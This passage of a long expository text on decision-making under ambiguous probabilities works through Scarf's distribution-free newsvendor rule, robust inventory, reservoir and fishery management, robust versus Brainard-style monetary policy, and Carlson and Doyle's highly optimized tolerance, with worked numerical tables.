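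This result conflicts with Miao's rule. The insurer in the examples is quite willing to shift consumption over time (its elasticity of substitution is 1.5), and in Miao's model such a consumer responds to ambiguous returns by spending more now. In the solution that Dadzie and colleagues derive, consumption is a fixed multiple of wealth adjusted for the liability and future opportunities, so worse opportunities reduce consumption directly, and no separate term captures the weaker incentive to save. Their insurer also holds fewer of the assets that earn a premium, so lower initial spending need not leave it richer later. The examples are therefore weak evidence that distrust of returns leads to accumulation.

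Ambiguous returns can also lead people to save nothing. Gomes (2014), in *A Note on Uncertainty in Savings Decisions*, finds that this is optimal over a range of incomes. Suppose a consumer with logarithmic utility will earn 100 next year and gives both years equal weight. They can save or borrow at a gross return somewhere between 0.9 and 1.2. They judge each choice by its worst case, which is the low return for saving and the high return for borrowing. They therefore save only if they earn more than about 111 this year, and borrow only if they earn less than about 83. Between those incomes, they spend exactly what they earn, for the same reason that the banker in the flood example held nothing. A consumer who trusted a return of 1.05 would spend exactly what they earn only if their income were about 95.

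## Storing goods when the probabilities are unknown

Unlike a household that saves money it can later spend on anything, a shop that stocks up turns money into one particular good, which may not sell. In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf asked how much a shop should order if it knows only the average and standard deviation of demand. The shop decides only how much to stock, so the problem shows directly when distrust leads to stockpiling.

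### Scarf's rule

The shop buys Q units for c each before the season and sells them at price p. Leftover units are worthless. Demand D has mean μ and standard deviation s. The shop's set of models contains every distribution with this mean and standard deviation, and the shop chooses Q by applying the maxmin rule to its expected profit.

*Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) derives the rule from a limit on the average shortage. The shortage is D − Q if demand exceeds the order and zero otherwise, which can be written as ½(|D − Q| + D − Q). The average of |D − Q| is at most √(s² + (Q − μ)²), so expected profit is at least

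pμ − cQ − (p/2)(√(s² + (Q − μ)²) − (Q − μ)).

This is highest when (Q − μ)/√(s² + (Q − μ)²) equals 1 − 2c/p. Solving for Q gives Scarf's rule:

Q = μ + (s/2)(√((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c))).

The rule needs a correction because demand cannot be negative. The best order is zero if the margin, (p − c)/p, is below s²/(μ² + s²), as Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) state in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*.

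Suppose μ is 100, s is 30 and the price is $100. The table compares Scarf's order with that of a shop that is sure demand is normally distributed. That shop adds units as long as the chance of selling the next one is above c/p.

| Unit cost | Margin | Order of the distrustful shop | Order of the shop that trusts a normal distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 0.99 | 248 | 170 |
| $5 | 0.95 | 162 | 149 |
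| $20 | 0.80 | 122.5 | 125 |
| $50 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| $80 | 0.20 | 77.5 | 75 |
| $95 | 0.05 | 0 | 51 |

When a unit costs $5, a lost sale costs the shop $95 and a leftover unit only $5, so the distrustful shop worries most about a rare rush of customers. Its worst-case model gives a 95 percent chance of demand for 93 units and a 5 percent chance of demand for 231. When a unit costs $95, the shop worries instead that nobody will come. Its worst-case model then gives an 8.3 percent chance of no demand and a 91.7 percent chance of demand for 109 units. Even the first unit would bring in only $91.70 on average, less than its $95 cost, so the shop orders nothing. The order is still about 55 units when the margin is just above 0.083, and it drops to zero below that threshold.

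Distrust raises the order substantially only when running short costs much more than having too much. For margins between about 0.12 and 0.88, the distrustful shop's order is slightly closer to average demand than the other shop's, so it orders a little more when the margin is low and a little less when it is high. The two orders never differ by more than three units in this range.

The comparison also depends on which distribution the other shop trusts. Suppose s is 100 instead of 30, and the other shop is sure that demand is exponential, a skewed distribution in which small values are most common. At a margin of one half, that shop orders 69. The distrustful shop orders nothing just below this margin and about 100 just above it.

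### What the extra stock buys

At a unit cost of $5, the distrustful shop buys about 13 more units than the other shop, for $63. This raises its lowest possible expected profit from $8,833 to $8,846. If demand is normally distributed, the larger order lowers expected profit by about $22. Das and colleagues report that Gallego and Moon, who compared the two orders under normal demand, also found little loss of profit over a wide range of margins.

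The distrustful shop has more stock but $63 less in the bank. The total value of what it owns is unchanged, with less held as cash, which has more uses than stock.

Gallego and Moon's *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993) extends the rule to a shop that can buy a second time. Suppose the shop in the example distrusts its forecast as much as before, but can now reliably buy more units for $10 each after it sees the demand. Running short then costs only an extra $5 per unit, the same as a leftover, so the shop cuts its first order from 162 to 100 and relies on the supplier instead of extra stock.

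A large stock is also poor evidence of distrust, because a shop that fully trusts its model may order the same amount. Das and colleagues show that Scarf's order is exactly optimal for one particular distribution, in which extreme demand is so common that the variance is infinite. This helps explain why the order is useful when some demand is heavy-tailed. When they mixed a small share of such demand into an ordinary distribution in numerical experiments, Scarf's order did better at high margins than the best order for the ordinary distribution alone.

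Distrust affected an investor like extra risk aversion, but the two have opposite effects on a shop with a high margin. The shop orders more if it distrusts the assumed shape of the demand distribution, and less if it is averse to losses, because unsold stock causes the loss. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) combines the two and finds that strong aversion to downside risk reduces the order below average demand, and to zero if demand is uncertain enough.

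### Restocking many times

A shop that restocks every week can carry leftovers forward, so it also has to consider how demand in one week relates to demand in the next. *Distributionally robust inventory control when demand is a martingale* (Xin and Goldberg, 2015) compares two versions of this problem. In both, the shop knows only the average and maximum demand. It pays $1 to hold an unsold unit for a week and b dollars for each unit it delivers a week late.

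In the first version, which Alexander Shapiro had solved earlier, demand is independent from week to week. In the worst case, demand is then always either zero or the maximum. If average demand is 100 and the maximum is 400, the maximum has a probability of 1/4. Each additional unit in stock, up to 400, saves b dollars with probability 1/4 and costs $1 with probability 3/4, so it is worth having only if b is above 3. The distrustful shop therefore stocks 400 units if b = 4, but if b = 2 it holds nothing and serves every customer late. A shop that trusts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 would hold 125 units if b = 4 and 113 if b = 2. A modest change in the cost of delay can thus determine whether distrust more than triples the stock or eliminates it.

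In the second version, demand is a martingale, meaning that expected demand next week equals actual demand this week. If demand reaches zero, it has to stay there, because it cannot be negative and its average must remain zero. Xin and Goldberg prove that the worst case for a shop following the best policy is that its product becomes obsolete at a random time, leaving it with stock it can never sell. The shop now has a reason to keep its stock down, although it knows only the average and maximum of next week's demand.

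Leng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control*, apply this approach to stations where electric cars exchange flat batteries for charged ones. A station's operator can order charged batteries from a central depot, but some of the flat batteries recharge on site before the next period. If enough of them do, the operator has no reason to order from the depot until the last period. If the operator believes that demand may drift upwards, and plans far enough ahead, the best policy can be to fill the station completely. The robust policy did best in their experiments when demand varied widely and the station had little past data.

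In the model, the number of batteries at the station is fixed, and each charged battery from the depot replaces a flat one, so filling up does not increase the total. A distrustful operator who fills the rack gains readiness, much as an investor who sells shares gains safety.

Distrust can also both raise and lower production within one model. In an example from *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026), a factory makes two products, and a small shortage costs it twice as much as an equally small surplus. When the first product is exactly in balance and the second has a small surplus, raising the level of ambiguity from 0 to 0.4 increases production of the first from 51 to 79 percent of capacity. But ambiguity also lowers the largest backlog at which the factory produces at full capacity, from about 2.0 units to about 1.4. The cost of a backlog levels off as the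 backlog grows, so a factory that is already far behind gains little by catching up.

### Water in a reservoir

People who manage a natural stock usually build it up by taking less from it. Roseta-Palma and Xepapadeas (2004), in *Robust Control in Water Management*, begin with a farmer who has no reason to build up a stock because there is no next season. The farmer must decide how much river water to pump before knowing how much rain will fall. Pumping costs e per unit, and an imagined opponent can reduce average rainfall by h but incurs a penalty of θh².

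At the best choice, one more unit of water is worth what it costs to pump, e, so the opponent gains e from each unit of rain it removes. It stops when the penalty for removing another unit, 2θh, reaches e. The feared shortfall is therefore e/(2θ). The farmer pumps exactly that much extra to make up for it, so caution here increases the amount of water taken from the river. If the baseline is right, the crop gets too much water. Roseta-Palma and Xepapadeas note that farmers in places with variable rainfall tend to over-irrigate.

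They then add a reservoir, so that using water now leaves less for later. Their numerical example uses figures for tomato growing in southern Portugal, with water measured in cubic metres per hectare. If P is current rainfall and S is the amount stored, the manager draws

- 7,617 − 2.69P + 1.77S when fully trusting the rainfall model, and
- 7,116 − 2.27P + 1.80S when distrusting it, with θ = 100.

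The table applies these rules to a reservoir that holds 1,000.

| Rainfall | Drawn by the trusting manager | Drawn by the distrustful manager | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 8,043 | 7,782 | −261 |
| 1,000 | 6,697 | 6,647 | −50 |
| 2,000 | 4,005 | 4,377 | +372 |
| 3,000 | 1,314 | 2,108 | +794 |

A manager who distrusts their model saves a little water in dry periods for fear of emptying the reservoir. In wet periods, the manager uses considerably more water, for the same reason as the farmer by the river.

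The rules imply that the distrustful manager ends up with less water than the trusting one, despite the restraint in dry weather. In the example, 40 percent of the rain flows into the reservoir, which loses a tenth of its contents each year. If rainfall stayed at 5,000 a year (500 millimetres), the trusting manager's reservoir would settle at about 4,190 and the distrustful manager's at about 3,280. The distrustful manager holds back water only in droughts so severe that either rule would empty the reservoir within months. These results come from one set of parameters, and Roseta-Palma and Xepapadeas did not calculate a detection error probability to check whether θ = 100 is a reasonable degree of distrust.

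### Fish and other living stocks

Unlike water, living stocks reproduce. Vardas and Xepapadeas (2008), in *Model Uncertainty, Ambiguity and the Precautionary Principle*, consider a manager of two species that compete for space, such as two kinds of fish in a lake. The manager controls each species' removal rate, which includes natural deaths as well as the catch. When both rates are 0.5, each stock settles at 0.294, on a scale where 1 is the level it would reach without competition or removals.

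The manager suspects that the species may grow more slowly than the baseline model predicts, and wants the expected stocks in the worst case to be as large as those the baseline predicts. When the random shocks to the two species have a correlation of 0.71, this requires the following changes.

| | Removal rates | Long-run stocks at those rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager who trusts the baseline | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.29 and 0.29 |
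| Distrustful manager, period 1 | 0.43 and 0.43 | 0.33 and 0.34 |
| Distrustful manager, period 2 | 0.37 and 0.36 | 0.37 and 0.38 |
| Distrustful manager, period 3 | 0.24 and 0.23 | 0.43 and 0.47 |

The manager removes about 14 percent less in the first period and less than half as much in the third. If the baseline is right, the lake ends up with many more fish than planned. This is accumulation, because the manager gives up something now and on average owns more later, like the consumer who saves for fear of a lower income. However, the extra fish have few uses other than being caught or left in the lake.

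However, the cuts in the table depend largely on the assumption that the manager has a fixed target for the stocks. A worse growth forecast makes a fixed target harder to reach, so some restraint is almost inevitable. Vardas and Xepapadeas also derive the best policy for a manager who weighs the value of the catch against the value of living fish. Distrust adds one term to that policy, but they do not calculate its size. We therefore cannot tell from these cuts how much a manager who is free to choose the target would hold back.

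The cuts also depend on the correlation between the species. With a correlation of −0.71, the first-period cuts shrink to 0.033 and 0.024. With a correlation of −0.99, if the manager keeps the original long-run stocks as the goal, the first species needs a cut of 0.025, but the manager can remove 0.008 more of the second because the worst case for the first species is then good for the second.

A fisher who values only the catch faces the same choice as Miao's saver with an uncertain return, because fish left in the water may grow more slowly than expected. Doubt about growth therefore makes the fisher leave more fish if relative risk aversion is above 1, and fewer if it is below 1. This assumes the fisher owns the stock. If other boats can catch the fish left behind, the fisher has less reason to leave them.

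## Acting against an imagined opponent: caution, forceful response and control of the surroundings

Engineers developed robust control for problems in which an agent's action changes the outcome it is uncertain about, as when a farmer pumps water out of a flooded field rather than only living on stored grain. Economists have mostly applied it to central banks, which move interest rates to keep inflation near a target without knowing exactly how the economy works. Economists disagree about whether a central bank that distrusts its model should respond to bad news more weakly or more forcefully. The answer also determines how much of its resources a distrustful agent will use to control its surroundings.

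### The game behind H-infinity control

Suppose 80 percent of any excess water in the field remains the next day. An imagined opponent can add or remove water each day, as long as the average of the squared daily amounts stays within a limit. If the opponent adds one centimetre every day, the excess builds up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 centimetres. If it adds a centimetre one day and removes one the next, the level settles into a swing of only 1/(1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.56 centimetres above and below normal.

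The table shows how much the field amplifies different disturbances, measured as the typical size of the excess divided by the typical size of the disturbance. The last column shows the amplification with a pump that cuts the share of water left after a day to 50 percent.

| Disturbance | Without the pump | With the pump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same push every day | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Independent random amounts | 1.67 | 1.15 |
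| A cycle lasting eight days | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| A push that changes direction daily | 0.56 | 0.67 |

For a farmer who expects independent random rain, the pump cuts amplification by 31 percent. A farmer who imagines an opponent looks instead at the pattern that the field amplifies most, which is the steady push. The pump cuts that amplification by 60 percent, so this farmer has a stronger reason to use it. (It also makes the fastest swings slightly larger, an example of the limits on feedback in engineered systems.)

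In H-infinity control, the agent picks the rule that minimizes the largest amplification, known as the H-infinity norm. The agent commits to a rule, and the opponent then chooses the disturbance that does the most harm under it. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, show that a central bank faces this problem if it guards against every combination of shocks and modelling errors up to a given total size.

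Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, point out that such an opponent can imitate wrong coefficients, nonlinear relationships and persistent shocks. They compare the agent to an engineer who programs a rocket to land close to its target even if the assumed laws of motion are slightly wrong. An engineer who trusted those laws could aim for a perfect hit, but the rocket might go far astray.

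The penalty version of robust control is a milder form of this game. In the field without a pump, a steady push produces 25 units of squared excess for each unit of squared disturbance. If the farmer's loss is the squared excess and the penalty θ is below 25, a larger push always adds more to the loss than to the opponent's penalty, so the opponent can gain by doing unlimited harm. The robust saver also faced this breakdown point, and as θ falls towards it, the penalty rule approaches the H-infinity rule.

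### Brainard's case for a weaker response

The economist William Brainard reached a different conclusion in 1967. His policymaker wants to close a gap x between an outcome and its target. Each unit of action r closes k of the gap on average, but this effect varies with standard deviation σ. Apart from outside shocks, the expected squared miss is

(x − kr)² + σ²r².

The best action, as Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, shows, is

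r = x/(k + σ²/k).

With a gap of 1, an average effect of 1 and σ = 0.5, the policymaker sets r to 0.8. A policymaker sure of the effect would set r to 1 and expect to close the gap. When the gap is nearly closed, a little more action hardly reduces the average miss but still makes the result less predictable.

In Hansen and Sargent's equation w = A + Bδ + Cε, Brainard's attenuation comes from doubt about B, the effect of the policymaker's decision. Doubt about outside shocks doesn't cause attenuation, because the shocks add the same variance whatever the policymaker does.

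Central bankers often cite this result. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, quote Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, who defended a modest decision in 2019 by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps." But Brainard's policymaker knows the odds of every possible effect of a policy. When economists replaced those odds with an imagined opponent, most early studies found that the policymaker should take larger steps.

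### Robust policies that respond more strongly

In a comment on Laurence Ball's *Policy Rules for Open Economies*, Sargent (1999) applied the penalty version to Ball's model of a small economy that trades with the rest of the world. In the table, σ = −1/θ measures distrust, as it did for the robust saver. The response columns show how far the central bank moves the interest rate for each unit of output or long-run inflation.

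| σ | Response to output | Response to inflation | Largest amplification | Amplification of independent shocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.82 | 3.13 | 1.57 |
| −0.1 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 2.68 | 1.61 |
| −0.2 | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.22 | 1.97 |

A little distrust has only a small downside here. Moving σ from 0 to −0.1 cuts the largest amplification by 14 percent and raises the amplification of independent shocks by less than 3 percent. Moving it from −0.1 to −0.2 cuts the largest amplification by another 17 percent, but raises the amplification of independent shocks by 22 percent.

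The bank acts more forcefully because the worst-case shocks it considers are larger than the baseline model predicts and tend to repeat. A rise in inflation that the baseline treats as temporary could be the first of several, so the bank tightens policy more. Sargent concludes that caution does not always mean doing less, and that its meaning depends on the baseline model.

In *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, Giannoni (2002) reaches a similar result when two specific coefficients in a model of the US economy are uncertain. Shocks change the natural rate of interest, the rate at which output stays at its normal level. The central bank could keep inflation and output steady by following the natural rate exactly, but it also dislikes volatile interest rates, so it follows the natural rate only partway.

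The opponent may choose any values within the 95 percent confidence intervals of the two coefficients. It picks those that make spending most sensitive to interest rates and prices most sensitive to spending. These values also make the bank's policy more powerful, but the part of each shock that the bank leaves uncorrected now does more harm. The bank therefore follows the natural rate more closely.

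If the response to output stays at 0.5, the response to inflation rises from 2.2 to 8.3. Inflation then moves less, and the typical size of interest-rate movements rises by only 19 percent. The robust rule reduces the worst-case loss from 3.30 to 3.02, but raises the loss from 2.28 to 2.46 if the original estimates are right. In *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, Giannoni finds that stronger responses remain likely when the bank also distrusts its description of the shocks.

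Onatski and Stock tested several kinds of doubt in one small model of the US economy, and most of them made policy more aggressive. Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, describe an exception. They find that a central bank that is unsure how long past inflation and output continue to affect the economy should respond cautiously to inflation but forcefully to output.

Onatski and Williams also trace much of the aggressiveness in robust rules to fears about very slow changes. In their model, an increase in output above its normal level can raise inflation for a very long time unless the bank acts. They think such a simple model should not guide policy on changes this slow. When they considered only errors in cycles of 6 to 32 quarters, robust policy became less aggressive. In the flooded field, likewise, the pump works very well against a steady push but reduces the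 effect of an eight-day cycle only from 1.40 to 1.36. If the opponent could use only eight-day cycles, the farmer would have little reason to pump.

More recent work with many models also supports restraint. In *Robust frequency-based monetary policy rules*, Dück and Verona (2023) looked for rules that perform well across 9 models of the euro area and 29 of the United States. They found that central banks should respond less to inflation if they want to stabilise only certain kinds of fluctuation, and that uncertainty about which model is right is a reason to respond even less.

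### Where the doubt lies

Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, argues that planning for the worst case may or may not make policy aggressive, depending on what the agent doubts.

Suppose a flood leaves one unit of water in the field, and a fraction ρ will remain tomorrow if the farmer does nothing. Pumping out u units leaves ρ − u. Pumping is costly, and the crop suffers if the field is too wet or too dry, so the loss is

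u² + (ρ − u)².

A farmer who knows ρ pumps out half of what would remain and loses ρ²/2. With ρ = 0.7, the farmer pumps 0.35 and loses 0.245. If the farmer knows only that ρ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the worst case for any sensible amount of pumping is 0.9, because that leaves the most water. The robust farmer therefore pumps 0.45, and the worst possible loss is 0.405.

| Amount pumped | Loss if ρ = 0.5 | Loss if ρ = 0.7 | Loss if ρ = 0.9 |
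| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 0.145 | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| 0.45 | 0.205 | 0.265 | 0.405 |

The extra pumping lowers the loss by 0.02 in the worst case but raises it by 0.02 in the middle case and 0.06 in the best one. A Bayesian farmer, who gives each model a probability and minimises the average loss, would pump only 0.35 if 0.5 and 0.9 were equally likely. In this problem, then, planning for the worst case makes the response stronger.

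Barlevy's own example shows that a Bayesian can also respond more strongly. A policymaker must choose one rule for all future periods and responds to each shock by offsetting a times the previous one. A fraction ρ of each shock actually carries over, so the policymaker's error adds an amount proportional to

(ρ − a)²/(1 − ρ²)

to the average loss. The denominator shrinks as ρ approaches 1, because lasting shocks build up into larger swings. A policymaker who is sure that ρ is 0.7 sets a to 0.70. If ρ may lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, a robust policymaker balances the losses at the two ends and chooses 0.77. A Bayesian who considers the two ends equally likely chooses 0.82. Both respond more because underestimating persistence does more harm than overestimating it, and the Bayesian does so without focusing on the worst case.

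Now suppose the farmer has no pump but can open a sluice gate between the field and the river. Opening it by u removes ku units of water, which leaves a loss of (1 − ku)². Opening the gate drains the field if the river is lower than the field (k > 0) and lets more water in if the river is higher (k < 0).

A farmer who leaves the gate shut has a loss of 1. If k could be positive or negative, opening the gate by any amount risks a loss above 1, so the robust farmer keeps it shut. The next table compares this farmer with a Bayesian who thinks the two ends of k's range are equally likely. The best estimate of k is 1 in every row.

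| Possible effect k | Opening chosen by the Bayesian | Opening chosen by the robust farmer | Worst loss for the robust farmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| −0.1 to 2.1 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.00 |

The Bayesian farmer reduces the opening gradually as doubt about the gate's effect grows, as Brainard recommended. The robust farmer keeps the opening at 1 as long as the gate is certain to help, because that setting balances the danger of draining too little against the danger of draining too much. Once the gate might make the flood worse, the robust farmer stops using it. When the range of possible effects is exactly 0 to 2, every opening between 0 and 1 has the same worst loss, so a tiny change in the range can switch the farmer from an opening of 1 to 0.

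Lopsided uncertainty about k changes the response even when the sign of k is known. If the best estimate is still 1 but k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3, the robust farmer opens the gate by only 0.57, for fear of draining too much. If k could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2, the farmer opens it by 1.43, for fear of draining too little.

Barlevy mentions another case for inaction, from Kocherlakota and Phelan (2009). In their model, a government's power to intervene cannot improve on the best outcome, but it makes an additional, worse outcome possible. A government that plans for the worst case therefore gives up the power.

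A policy with more than one target can respond forcefully to one and cautiously to another. In a simplified version of Giannoni's problem, Barlevy considers a central bank that fears it can reduce inflation only with a large loss of output. This fear leads the bank to try harder to keep output steady and to let inflation vary more.

### The price of control and the price of information

Instead of pumping after each flood, the farmer could change the field. Suppose a contractor offers to lay a drain that fixes ρ at 0.7. The robust farmer's worst-case loss would fall from 0.405 to 0.245, so the farmer would pay up to 0.16, in the same units as the loss.

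The Bayesian farmer has an expected loss of 0.285 without the drain and would pay only 0.04 for it. This farmer already expects ρ to average 0.7, so the drain only removes the variation around that value. The robust farmer plans for a ρ of 0.9 and therefore sees the drain as a large improvement.

The contractor also offers a survey that reveals ρ but does not change the field. With the survey, the Bayesian could pump 0.25 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.45 when it is 0.9. This would lower the expected loss from 0.285 to 0.265, so the survey is worth 0.02. The robust farmer would pay nothing for it, because if the survey found that ρ was 0.9, the farmer would pump 0.45 as already planned, and the worst loss would still be 0.405.

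| Offer | Most the robust farmer would pay | Most the Bayesian would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A drain that fixes ρ at 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| A drain that keeps ρ from exceeding 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.095 |
| A survey that reveals ρ | 0 | 0.02 |
| A drain that fixes ρ at 0.9 | 0 | −0.12 |

The other offers show that a robust agent with this kind of doubt pays to make the worst case less bad, not for predictability as such. The robust farmer pays no more for a fixed ρ than for an upper limit on it, and would accept a free drain that makes the worst case certain. The Bayesian would demand 0.12 to accept that drain.

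Information can be worth more when the agent doubts its own influence. If the gate's effect k lies between 0.5 and 1.5, a survey that reveals k lets the farmer remove exactly the right amount of water. This survey is worth 0.25 to the robust farmer, because it reduces the worst loss from 0.25 to zero. It is worth 0.20 to a Bayesian who thinks the two ends equally likely. The survey of ρ was worthless because the robust farmer had already chosen the best action for the worst-case value. Here, no single value of k is the worst case for a gate opened by 1. But if k might be zero, the survey could reveal that the gate is useless, so it is again worth nothing to the robust farmer.

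### When the intervention is itself in doubt

The drain was worth 0.16 because the farmer trusted it completely. Suppose instead that it could leave ρ anywhere within d of 0.7. The robust farmer's worst loss with the drain is then (0.7 + d)²/2. The Bayesian now considers 0.7 − d and 0.7 + d equally likely. The table gives the most that each farmer would pay for the drain.

| Doubt about the drain, d | Robust farmer | Bayesian farmer |
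| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.095 | −0.05 |

A modest doubt cuts what the robust farmer will pay for the drain by nearly half, but what the Bayesian farmer will pay by only a quarter. When the drain is as uncertain as the untouched field, neither farmer wants it. When the drain is more uncertain than the field, both would pay to avoid it, and the robust farmer would pay more.

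In general, an agent has more reason to control its surroundings when it distrusts them, and less when it distrusts its own influence over them. An agent with both doubts has to compare the worst outcome of intervening with the worst outcome of not intervening. The farmer buys the drain if 0.7 + d is below 0.9, regardless of the average result.

This kind of control differs from building up resources. The farmer who buys the drain has less money but more power over one field. In the example, the farmer has no reason to want power over anything else, and an upper limit on ρ is as good as complete control of it. A farmer who doubted many things at once might prefer money or a movable pump, which could help with several of them, depending on what each tool cost and how much the farmer trusted it.

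### Objections to planning for the worst case

The results depend on which models the agent takes seriously. In the flooded field, only the upper limit of ρ matters. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 increases robust pumping from 0.45 to 0.50, while reducing the lower limit from 0.5 to 0.3 changes nothing. Critics object that economists choose such limits arbitrarily.

Barlevy contrasts this with a puzzle that Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker is one mile from a straight road but does not know its direction and cannot see it through the trees. The hiker wants a path that makes the longest possible walk to the road as short as possible. Walking a mile in any direction and then following a circle around the starting point could take 7.28 miles. Leaving the circle three quarters of the way round and walking straight ahead reduces the maximum to 6.71 miles. In 1957 John Isbell found the best path,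 which never takes more than about 6.40 miles. The hiker's situation determines the set of possibilities, because the road must touch the circle of radius one mile around the starting point, but a central bank's situation does not give it such a set.

One reply is to set the limits with detection error probabilities, but the agent must still decide which kinds of error to consider. Onatski and Williams give an example in which a rule that resists arbitrary shocks of a given size becomes unstable after a small change in the model's coefficients. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) find that robust methods improve policy only when the policymaker tailors them carefully to the problem. In their study, the method that assumes least about the errors is too strong.

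Another objection is that one extreme and unlikely model can determine the whole policy. The economist Lars Svensson argues that if policymakers did assign probabilities, they might give almost none to the models at the edge of the set. Barlevy replies that the agent uses a worst-case rule because it cannot assign probabilities, so nobody can show that the worst case is unlikely. He adds that the best policy for the worst case is usually close to the best for similar cases.

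The flooded field gives each side some support. Pumping 0.45 does better than pumping 0.35 when ρ is above 0.8, which is a quarter of the range, and worse over the rest. The sluice gate is a harder case for the defenders. Near the point where the sign of k comes into doubt, a robust agent may completely change its policy for a tiny gain in the worst case and accept much larger losses elsewhere. Barlevy concedes that such a small gain seems to have too much influence over the policy.

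The economist Christopher Sims objects that worst-case rules violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would prefer one action to another whichever of two events occurred should also prefer it before knowing which will occur. In theory, other people can offer someone who violates the principle a series of bets that the person will accept and almost surely lose. Barlevy replies that expected-utility maximisers can fall into other traps of this kind, and that a policymaker who knows about the danger may still prefer to guard against the worst case.

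Sims still sees a use for robust policies. A policymaker can work out which beliefs would justify the robust policy, then judge whether those beliefs are reasonable. In the flooded field, a Bayesian would pump 0.45 only if the average value of ρ were 0.9, which means being certain of the worst case.

In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) carried out this exercise with four models that the European Central Bank used. To justify the worst-case policy, a policymaker would have to put most weight on the model in which the economy is hardest to stabilise. Each 1 percent cut in the worst-case loss raised the average loss by only about 1 percent, but no policy could reduce the worst-case loss by more than 7 percent compared with a Bayesian policy that gave the four models equal weight. The worst-case policy was also less tolerant of small errors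 in its own settings. Kuester and Wieland recommend a compromise that assigns probabilities to the models but gives extra weight to the worst one.

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms Ellsberg challenged, proposed in 1951 that agents should minimise their greatest possible regret instead. Regret is the difference between the actual loss and the smallest loss possible under the true model. In the flooded field it equals 2(u − ρ/2)². Pumping 0.35 minimises the greatest regret, and a farmer who is sure that ρ is 0.7 would pump the same amount. But the sluice gate still stays shut under this rule when k may have either sign, because opening it could cause more regret than leaving it alone. In these examples, minimising regret therefore removes the reason for a stronger response but not the reason for inaction.

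### When others expect caution

Leaving things alone can also do harm if other people expect it. Dupraz and colleagues study this problem in a central bank that follows Brainard's advice. Inflation depends partly on what firms and households expect it to be, because they set prices and wages in advance.

Suppose everyone foresees a shock that will push inflation one percentage point below target. Cutting the real interest rate, the rate after allowing for inflation, raises inflation by the same amount on average. The bank is unsure of this effect, so it offsets only 80 percent of any gap it sees. If expectations stayed at the target, it would cut the rate by 0.8 points, and inflation would end up 0.2 points below target.

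However, people know that the bank will hold back, so they expect inflation below target, and this pushes actual inflation down further. Let e be the expected shortfall. The gap is now 1 + e and the bank leaves a fifth of it, so expectations prove correct only if

e = 0.2(1 + e),

which gives e = 0.25. The bank then offsets 80 percent of 1.25 and so cuts the real rate by exactly 1 point, as much as a fully confident bank would.

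| | Cut in the real rate | Shortfall in inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident bank | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cautious bank, if expectations stayed at the target | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Cautious bank, when people foresee its caution | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The cautious bank ends up acting as forcefully as a confident one, with worse inflation. Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. If people update their expectations slowly, the cautious bank can hold back at first but has to cut rates further as expectations adjust. Its nominal interest rate may even have to fall further than a confident bank's. If rates are already near their lower limit, the bank may then have to rely on measures whose effects are less certain.

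The bias arises because the bank makes each decision separately and takes expectations as given. A bank that could commit to a full response would keep expectations at the target. Dupraz and colleagues therefore suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, even though that banker would respond too strongly to unforeseen shocks.

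## Engineered systems that withstand expected failures and break under others

A central bank can revise its policy every few weeks, but the designers of a power grid or an aircraft must decide in advance which failures the system should survive. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle argued that optimising a system against expected failures tends to make it very sensitive to unexpected ones. They called the result highly optimized tolerance.

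### A forest planted for known sparks

Carlson and Doyle illustrate the idea in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a forest on a square grid. Each cell holds a tree or stays empty. One spark lands on a random cell. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads through all connected trees and stops at empty cells. The forester knows how likely the spark is to land on each cell and wants the highest yield, the average share of the grid that still has trees after the fire. Leaving a cell empty can help form a firebreak, but it also means planting one fewer tree.

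Planting trees at random gives poor results. In a large forest planted this way, fires stay small until trees cover about 59 percent of the cells. Above that density, most trees belong to one connected cluster, so a single spark can burn much of the forest.

Carlson and Doyle simulated a more careful forester on a 32 × 32 grid, with sparks most likely near one corner. Their program started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. It reached yields above 0.9. The trees formed compact patches surrounded by unbroken firebreaks, with smaller patches where sparks were more common.

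### Why rare fires are large

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a smoothed version of the model. Suppose the forest has an area of 1, and p is the density of sparks at some point. If the patch there has area s, a spark burns s. Smaller patches need more firebreak for each unit of land, in proportion to 1/√s. With k as the cost of firebreaks, the expected loss per unit of land is

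ps + 2k/√s.

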